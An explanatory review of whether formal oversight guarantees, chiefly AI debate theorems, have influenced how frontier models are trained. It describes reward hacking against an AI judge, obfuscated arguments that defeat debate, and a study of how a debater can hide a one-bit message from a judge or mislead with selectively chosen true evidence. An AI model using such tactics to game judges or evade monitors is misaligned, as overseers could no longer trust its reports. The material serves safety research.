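# Have Formal Oversight Guarantees Shaped How Frontier AI Models Are Trained?

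## What is an oversight guarantee, and what would count as influence on training?

An oversight guarantee is a theorem stating that, under listed assumptions, a procedure for supervising an AI system rewards or selects the behaviour its designers want. Researchers have worked towards such theorems for AI training since about 2016, mostly because AI systems may come to do work that the people in charge of them cannot reliably judge, a problem known as scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the term. The first, from Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training. The second, from Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, is "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", which is closer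 to what the theorems address.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. To judge whether any of this theory has changed how they are trained, it helps to start with what engineers do in practice.

### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network processes an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about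 Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a response, the response receives a score (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The main varieties of reinforcement learning differ in where the score comes from.

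In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it comes from people. They compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model r learns to predict their choices. The usual assumption is that a person shown prompt x prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The developer then trains the language model π to maximise

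E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. The penalty is there because r only approximates what people want, and optimising it hard enough will lead the model to outputs that r scores wrongly.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same training method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the judgements come from an AI instead of people. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as replacing the human comparison probability P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) with an AI proxy, P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). RLAIF is attractive largely because it is cheaper. By Lambert's figures, a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference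 less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy with little bias, while AI data have little noise and a lot of bias. The difference matters because an optimiser can exploit a consistent bias indefinitely but can't exploit random noise for long.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker. An AI judge's opinion does not qualify, however good the judge. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. In practice, training recipes combine verifiable rewards with other kinds. DeepSeek's R1, whose recipe Lambert considers the clearest public documentation of how to train a reasoning model, went through a long stretch of RLVR, another round of supervised fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning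 that combined verifiable rewards with learned preference rewards.

All of these can fail through reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes became the reward. The researchers used the true answers only to monitor this training. Reward on held-out problems kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. The same starting model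 reached about 77% when its reward came from the true answers.

The judge in that experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. This is the supervision problem on a small scale. Once the trainee is better than the judge, it can find mistakes that the judge will not notice, and further training makes it better at finding them. RLVR avoids this problem where a reliable check exists, but open-ended research and summaries of very long documents have no answer key.

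An oversight method would usually act at the step that produces the reward. It changes what the judge sees, who helps the judge, or what serves as the judge. Some methods also produce worked answers for the model to imitate, so they act in supervised fine-tuning too.

### The shape of a guarantee

A guarantee takes assumptions about the players, the judge and the optimisation, and derives a conclusion about behaviour. A toy version, simpler than any of the published theorems, shows how this works. Alice proposes a solution to a problem and Bob criticises it. A judge reads both. Alice's reward is r, the probability that the judge accepts her solution, and Bob's is 1 − r. (Kenton and colleagues used these same rewards in their debate runs.) Now suppose that:

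- whenever Alice's solution is wrong, Bob can find a critique after which the judge accepts it with probability at most δ;
- whenever it is right, the judge accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever Bob writes;
- Alice is able to find a right solution, and training brings the two players to an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

If δ is below one half, Alice gives a right solution, because a right one earns her at least 1 − δ, while a wrong one earns at most δ since Bob will use his best critique. This proof doesn't require the judge to be able to solve the problem, which is why such results appeal to people who worry about supervising systems more capable than themselves.

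The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, however. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote long ones and won on almost every prompt, because the judge was biased towards length. In terms of the toy theorem, this violated the second assumption, that right solutions survive whatever Bob writes. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. In a case like this the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the developer can't detect that from the mathematics alone.

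Four proposals recur in this literature. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which AI players argue before a judge whose verdict sets their rewards. The same year Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer and then trains a model to imitate the whole process. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the fourth, interactive proofs, in 1985. In these protocols, a limited verifier checks the claims of a stronger, untrusted prover by questioning it. AI researchers have since borrowed interactive proofs and the related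 tools of verifiable computation, which let a machine prove that it ran the required computation.

These approaches differ in how much has been proved about them. For many interactive proofs, there are theorems that the protocol itself is complete and sound, up to a small probability of error. A verifier is complete if it accepts true claims that are properly argued, and sound if it rejects false claims however they are argued. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved results about their own game, assuming that the person in it behaves as the model of the game requires. Debate has theorems too, but the judge in them is an efficient algorithm. Replacing that algorithm with a human or a language model relies on an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Amplification relies even more on this analogy. A weak machine that can delegate to others, which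 can delegate in turn, can solve problems far beyond its own ability, so perhaps a person with enough assistants can too. The 2018 proposal included experiments on small algorithmic tasks, but no theorem that the trained model would end up giving right answers.

### Four grades of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from a footnote to a changed training run, so it helps to have a scale, with a different kind of evidence needed for each level.

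1. **Someone cites the proposal or uses its vocabulary.** A reference list is enough to establish this.
2. **Someone tries it in a research experiment.** The evidence is a published experiment in which the method supervised a model. Kenton and colleagues' work is a good example: frontier developer, capable model, but a research run.
3. **A developer documents it in the training of a released model.** This takes a statement that ties the method to a named model, with enough detail to show what it contributed to the reward or the training data.
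4. **A developer documents it there and has checked the theorem's assumptions.** For the toy theorem, that would mean measuring how often wrong solutions survive the best critique available, how often right ones fall to a bad one, and whether training came anywhere near an equilibrium.

Only the last of these would be a guarantee in practice. It is hard to meet because measuring how often a judge is wrong requires knowing the right answers, and the tasks that need an oversight method are the ones without known answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason. A developer could check the assumptions on tasks with known answers and then argue that they hold elsewhere, but that argument would not be part of the theorem.

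The gap between the third and fourth grades is easiest to see in an example from outside oversight. Suppose a student model learns to imitate a teacher on text that the teacher wrote, and picks a different action from the teacher's at a fraction ε of steps. When the student writes its own text, one mistake leads it into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes. A classical analysis shows that its total loss over L steps can grow in proportion to εL². The DAgger algorithm lets the student act and has the teacher correct it in the situations it reaches, which can reduce the growth to εL. With L = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, this can reduce the loss from 100 to 0.1.

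Language-model developers now do something similar called on-policy distillation, and Lambert finds it in the recipes of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, among others. Researchers who developed the method drew the connection to DAgger themselves. But Lambert warns that the bound is only an analogy for language models, because they predict whole distributions over tokens and distillation measures error differently from the theorem. So the theorem helped explain why the method was worth trying, and developers used the method in released models even though the guarantee didn't carry over. An oversight theorem could affect training in the same way, and that would count as influence.

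### Resemblance and descent

A training practice can resemble a proposal without having come from it. RLHF resembles CIRL in that both require a machine to learn a reward from a person. But Lambert traces RLHF back through a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play, to an earlier method called TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions directly. TAMER is older than CIRL, so at least that part of RLHF's ancestry did not come from CIRL.

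A training practice that predates a proposal can't have come from it, but a later date doesn't establish that it did. Better evidence is a traceable path, such as the same people moving from the theory to the training team, or a developer naming the proposal when explaining a design choice. It also helps if the practice has some feature that would be odd without the proposal. For example, a critic whose reward is exactly one minus the solver's suggests that the practice came from debate. Using an AI model to grade another model's answers doesn't suggest this, because a hundredfold saving on labels is enough to explain it.

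Vague descriptions make influence on training harder to identify. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI said at the launch that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. This could mean that models graded Astra's answers or that they watched the training run for signs of trouble. Neither would require any of the four proposals, even though the description sounds like scalable oversight.

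### What secrecy does to the evidence

Developers publish only part of their training methods. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release, OpenAI writes that its models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The passage is almost identical to one in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI doesn't explain in either what supplies the reward. Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in a single sentence of their system card. Developers occasionally disclose more. For example, OpenAI reported that it scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy (flattering or over-agreeing with the user) and used the score as a reward, but did not say who or what did the scoring.

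A developer's silence about a method is evidence that it didn't use the method. The strength of that evidence depends on q, the probability that a developer who used the method would say so in public. A developer who never used it has nothing to report, so silence multiplies the odds that the method was used by 1 − q. The odds fall tenfold if q is 0.9, but only by a fifth if q is 0.2. Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there is "no documented case" of frontier developers using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their statement is about grade 3, and how strongly it suggests that nobody uses these protocols depends almost entirely on q.

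Nobody knows q, but it probably differs between methods. Developers have commercial reasons to hide methods that make models more capable. A supervision method backed by a theorem would also be good publicity for a company under pressure over safety, so silence about debate is likely to be somewhat better evidence of non-use than silence about, say, the mix of training data.

Citations can overstate or understate influence on training. A researcher may cite debate because it is the standard reference, or to explain why the team did something else, and an engineer may use the idea without citing it. A citation is stronger evidence of influence when it comes with a description of what the developer changed as a result.

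## What do the theorems about debate prove?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the player who gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one player can say nothing more that could change the judge's mind.

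Such a debate leaves out most of what could be said about Alaska and Bali. It follows a single line of argument, and a player who abandons that line to start another loses. If both players always choose their strongest reply, the line is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about their opening moves. This works only if, as the three researchers put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated that as an empirical claim about people and tasks. Their theorem is about a simpler game judged by an algorithm.

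### From checking answers to judging debates

The algorithm, H, runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power. How hard a question can H settle with their help?

If H has to answer the question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P, which are those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If one player may offer a solution x and H only checks it, the reachable problems are those in NP. Finding the factors of a large number is an example, since they are hard to find but easy to multiply together. In symbols, the answer is yes if

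∃x H(q, x),

which means that some x exists that H accepts. Now let Bob reply to Alice with a statement y. Alice wins only if she has a statement that survives every reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes NP, and complexity theorists generally believe it is far larger. One PSPACE problem is to decide who wins a board game with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. The tree of possible games is exponentially large, but a computer can explore it one branch at a time.

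The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof is two lines long, because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to apply this result to training. Supervised learning corresponds to P, because the person has to know the answer. Reinforcement learning from a person's judgements corresponds to NP, because the model can find answers that the person couldn't, but the person has to recognise a good one. Debate would go beyond both, to PSPACE. They called these correspondences "analogies only" and did not expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE.

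### A total of 1,024 numbers

An example shows where the extra power comes from. Alice claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000. The judge can look up any single number but has no time to add them all.

Alice first gives a subtotal for each half of the list, say 26,000 and 24,000, and the judge checks that they add up to 50,000. If the true total is 49,990, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half into two quarters of 256 numbers and gives a subtotal for each, Bob again points to a wrong one, and so on. After ten rounds a single number is left, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it is what she said. Otherwise Bob wins.

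An honest Alice can't lose this game, since all her subtotals are right and any path Bob chooses ends at a correct number. A dishonest Alice loses if Bob always picks a half that is wrong. The judge does ten small additions and one look-up. Doubling the list would add only one round, so a list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too long for any computer to read, would take a hundred rounds. The original paper has a similar example in which Alice claims to know how many primes are below some enormous number, and the judge ends up testing whether one number is prime.

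*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that the judge has to read. In its basic protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result at that step and the two inputs to it. For a computation with s steps, this comes to at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. The paper also proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. To achieve this, Alice writes out the judge's own reasoning too, so that Bob can point to a single step in it. There is a matching lower limit, because the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input.

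This result is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but it counts only the bits a person reads. One bit might be the answer to a question that takes a week to settle. The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the faulty step.

### Why the theorems have to "relativise"

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover, a result known as IP = PSPACE. One model would also be simpler to train than two, so it isn't obvious why a second debater is needed.

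This result needs the problem to have a precise mathematical definition, but the questions that matter for oversight often depend on what a person would say. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. A theorem relativises if it still holds when the judge and the players can all consult such an oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, so it can fail once the computation includes calls to an oracle.

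Roughly speaking, Shamir's verifier turns the computation into a polynomial and asks the prover for its value at random points, most of which don't correspond to any actual step. Suppose the 1,024 numbers are a person's ratings of the 1,024 pages of a contract. A verifier of this kind would need something like the rating of page 3.7, which doesn't exist. The halving game only uses ratings of real pages, so it works wherever the ratings come from. This is the main theoretical reason for having two players, since competition between them makes up for the loss of algebraic methods that can't be used with black-box judgement.

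A single prover can still succeed in special cases. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) worried that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, so they looked for protocols that need only one prover. They found some for computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and others for oracles that are low-degree polynomials. Human judgement is unlikely to be a low-degree polynomial, but the first condition is plausible for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence. A very similar condition appears in the recent work on debate.

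### Obfuscated arguments

In the halving game, Bob has to know which half contains the error. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 numbers is wrong, and each takes a long investigation to establish. Bob has learned from an independent source that the total is wrong, but he doesn't know where the error is. He can only guess, so he has an even chance of choosing the half with the error in each round, and he reaches the wrong number with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Otherwise, the judge looks up a correct number and Alice wins with a false total.

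Repeating the debate doesn't help much. The judge would need about 3,070 random paths for a 95% chance of hitting the wrong number even once, but could check the whole list with 1,024 lookups. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct total.

Researchers call an argument like Alice's an obfuscated argument, meaning a false argument with a flaw that neither player can locate. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be too hard to compute. This worry became more pressing after Beth Barnes and her colleagues at OpenAI ran debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this work, which began in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track, and one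 of them had to defend a wrong answer. The judges were online workers who had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument without being able to solve the problem.

At first, the dishonest debaters won by avoiding precise answers, or by using a vague word and deciding later what it had meant. The team changed the rules to stop this. One change, cross-examination, lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the time of an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

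But Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that one dishonest strategy survived all of these changes, and that they had no fix for it. In their recipe, a debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is "A implies F", and otherwise it is "A", so finding the false assertion means settling whether A is true. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement. Every repetition doubles the number of assertions and leaves one of them false, so after ten repetitions there are 1,024 assertions with one error among them, as in the list of numbers.

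The team found that it could build arguments like this for all the physics questions it had been studying. The honest arguments didn't look very different. Two honest argument trees, each less than half written out, already had around 30 parts, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the post gives no win rates, the questions came from one field, and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But it does show that the problem can arise when people argue in ordinary language, without any cryptography.

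Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use random numbers. Debate then loses nearly all the advantage it had seemed to have over simply checking a proof. An expert may be justifiably confident of an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Researchers had hoped debate could draw out this kind of knowledge.

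### Writing the whole argument out

The first repair, doubly-efficient debate, accepts that limit. In this version, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. In the example, she lists all 1,024 numbers. Bob works through them, finds the wrong one and points to it, and the judge checks that one. Obfuscation fails because every step is written out and simple enough for Bob to check.

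"Doubly efficient" means that the honest player needs only polynomial time and the judge far less. In the simplest version, human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. For an argument of T steps, the players' work is at most proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. The honest player wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so a dishonest model gains nothing from being much more capable than the honest one.

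Because people disagree with each other, another version has the oracle answer at random with some fixed probability. Suppose Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw, and has to state the probability that a person would agree the flaw exists, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters and checks whether the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. The theorem also assumes that small changes in people's answers have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If the oracle's probabilities shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount. Under this assumption, the judge accepts a right answer with probability at least 3/5 and a wrong one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

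The number of human judgements is then proportional to K² and again independent of T, but this "constant amount of human judgement" can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires the judge to detect an error of 1 in 600 in Alice's stated probability, and the formula for the number of samples gives about 20 million human judgements for one disputed step. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the researchers advise readers to trust the constants in their computer-checked version of the theorem over those in the paper.

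The theorems have two larger weaknesses. First, the debaters have to predict very accurately what people would say about any step, and those people have to be right, at least on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if human judgement is wrong about some questions. Second, somebody has to write the argument out. For a large software change, this would mean explaining why every line works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. A model may be able to recognise that its code is right without being able to produce such an explanation at a reasonable length.

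### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) goes back to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one instead of having to say which is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In each round, she earns a reward proportional to the size of his error if she is right about its direction, and is penalised if she is wrong. The rewards and penalties grow from round to round, and in the last round human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

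In the earlier example, one number in a list of 1,024 is wrong, and nobody can find it. Bob says that each half of the list has a probability of 1/2 of containing the error, each quarter 1/4, and so on down to 1/1,024 for a single number. Whichever path Alice takes, she will most likely end at a correct number, to which Bob gave a probability of 1,023/1,024 of being correct. His estimate was off by only 1/1,024, so Alice gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

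An honest Alice whose numbers are all correct would do no better against the same estimates. Telling these two cases apart would take about as much effort as checking every number. The theorem therefore has a stability condition. A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being overturned, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability, however the errors are correlated. A conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims to be true has ρ = q, because an error in one randomly chosen subclaim changes each subclaim with probability only 1/q but always overturns the conclusion. The claim that most studies support a drug is more stable if two thirds of them do. A sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to switch sides to overturn it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

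The guarantee has two halves. First, if Alice can find a stable way to split up the question and can answer all the parts, answering honestly gives her an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. Second, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she gets right, and his strategy doesn't need too much more computation than hers. Together these imply that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds to it. Here ε measures how nearly the conditions hold.

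Stability matters only for the first half. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice may fail to get credit for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this makes debate less useful but not less safe. The problem is serious in mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof, so they suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and keeping debate for the fuzzier ones.

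The guarantee is also an average over a distribution of questions, so Bob can still fail on a particular one. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into very few parts. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it uses a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the true answers, so training still has to find him.

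The history of this result is also a reason for caution, because the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. The error came from defining stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and are now coauthors.

### Sampling where the argument is sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice states the answers to her own subclaims. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a subclaim at random and continue the debate there.

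Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to a weight he assigns it. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors large enough to overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability number ρ of the earlier protocol. If Alice's conclusion is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

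Suppose Alice's claim depends on whether most of 99 papers support it, and she says two thirds do. If she is lying about the majority, about a quarter of the papers she cites must not support it, so Bob has about a 1/4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If each paper's claim depends in turn on 99 others, for three levels in total, there are about 970,000 items at the bottom, and random debates would catch a lie about once in 64 tries. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers supported her, a single bad one would overturn the result. Bob might have to check all 50, and the protocol lets him reject the argument for that reason alone.

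The guarantee now holds in the worst case, that is, for every individual question, whereas the earlier one held on average. Honesty is also now a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does, so Bob doesn't have to work out a response to Alice's particular way of cheating. He needs to understand the structure of her argument, but he doesn't need to know which of her subclaims are false.

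Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if human judgement is a black box. A checker that is right with probability 1 − ε has to make at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. In the 1,024-number example, each of the 10 rounds splits a claim into two parts that both have to be right, so ρ is 2 and d is 10. To be right 95% of the time, a checker has to look up at least 922 of the numbers. So when a single hidden error can ruin an argument, debate still requires checking almost all of it, unless one of the players knows where the error is.

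That settles much of what was unclear after the experiments at OpenAI. Debate saves effort when a debater can locate the flaw, or when an argument would need many flaws to reach a false conclusion. Better protocols might still exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some knowledge of how human judgement works. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as IP = PSPACE would require, but they think a weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption might help.

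### Winning moves that are not honest ones

If all the assumptions hold and the players reach an equilibrium, the theorems guarantee that an honest strategy wins, but other strategies can win too. In the halving game, if Alice's total is wrong because of one bad number in each half, Bob can win by pursuing either number, and the reward gives him no reason to prefer the more informative one. If her total is right, he loses whatever he does, so nothing discourages him from saying misleading things. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they hoped both players would try to tell the truth in all equilibria, but they didn't prove it. The prover-estimator theorem does cover every equilibrium of its type. However, it constrains only how often Alice's final answers are right, not how she argues for them.

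*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies what a player could do with this freedom. In its example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. The debater has plenty of evidence and picks the pieces that also suggest neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a belief about who is to blame, even though nobody asked the debater to address blame and no opponent had a reason to contest it.

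They proved a version of this for doubly-efficient debate with random human answers. In that protocol, Alice reports a probability at each step, and the judge tolerates small errors. Alice can use this tolerance to send a hidden one-bit message, by adding a small amount Δ to every probability for one value of the bit and subtracting it for the other. If Δ is below a threshold that depends on K, her chance of winning barely changes. But the information in the transcript about the bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, up to the full one bit.

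With K = 1 the threshold is 1/2,400, so the bound guarantees a substantial leak only when a debate runs to millions of steps. This channel therefore looks slow as an attack on a practical debate. A simpler example in the same paper is more troubling because it needs no false statements. A program searches a list for a marked item and may return any one that it finds. Every marked item is a correct answer, but a program that looks in one half of the list more often than the other can signal something by which item it returns. A judge who checks only whether the answer is correct has no grounds for objecting.

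Holland and colleagues partly fix this by letting Bob object when Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over many consecutive steps. Under this rule, an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who consistently shifts her estimates by more than a certain amount wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge must do more work to check the longer stretch, and the guarantee covers only this kind of steady bias. A debater who reports every probability accurately but presents true evidence selectively, as in the bridge example, would pass the test.

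## Has debate been used to train language models?

Researchers have trained language models on debate since at least 2023, but the published cases are all experiments, and many studies of debate do not train the debaters. In those studies, people or already trained models argue about a question, and the researchers measure whether reading the argument helps a judge pick the right answer more often. Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a training game, in which the judge's verdict becomes the debaters' reward and they learn to argue in whatever way wins.

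Debate can give different results when it is used in training than when it is used only at answering time. A judge who does well with arguments from a model that wasn't trained to debate may do badly once long training has taught the model which arguments mislead that judge. A study of debate at answering time can't detect this problem, but it takes far fewer resources and can show whether debate helps the judge at all.

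### Debates for a judge to read

In their first test, Irving and colleagues trained a judge but no debaters. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two search programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the right digit and the other to support a wrong one. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

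Debate experiments with language began with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The debaters could read the passage and the judge mostly couldn't, to simulate a gap in ability. As Kenton and colleagues recount, Alicia Parrish and others found in 2022 that one or two turns of argument between people did not significantly help human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, a baseline in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate had this advantage with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024 Akbir Khan and others found the advantage with language models too, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

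That last result is encouraging, because training makes debaters more persuasive. But the judge in these debates may have benefited mainly from seeing quotations from a passage it couldn't read. An earlier Google DeepMind study from 2024, also led by Zachary Kenton, tested debate without this advantage, using mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

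### The first trained debaters

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan described a version of debate that a team at Anthropic was working on, with debaters trained by self-play and a judge trained on questions with known answers. This version dropped the part of the proposal that the theorems depend on most, in which debaters work through a tree of claims and narrow their disagreement to one point. Instead, the judge assessed a single running dialogue as a whole. Radhakrishnan expected this to be less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and perhaps others impossible.

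Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael used the same approach in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They fine-tuned a Llama model to debate QuALITY questions, using a variant of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model. They also trained a calibrated judge because, as Michael explained in *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), the AI judge in an earlier study had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. None of the consultancy baselines showed a significant improvement of this kind.

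These experiments still assigned each debater a side, so half the time a model was learning to defend a wrong answer it had not chosen. They measured how often the judge was right, but a developer would care more about how often the trained model answers users correctly without a debate. The 2026 studies mostly measure that, or at least test whether debate could produce a reward good enough to improve the model's accuracy.

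### What a judge gets from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the reward without training any models. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a copy of that model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. The critic could agree with the proposer, so the setup was less adversarial than Irving and colleagues' game. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

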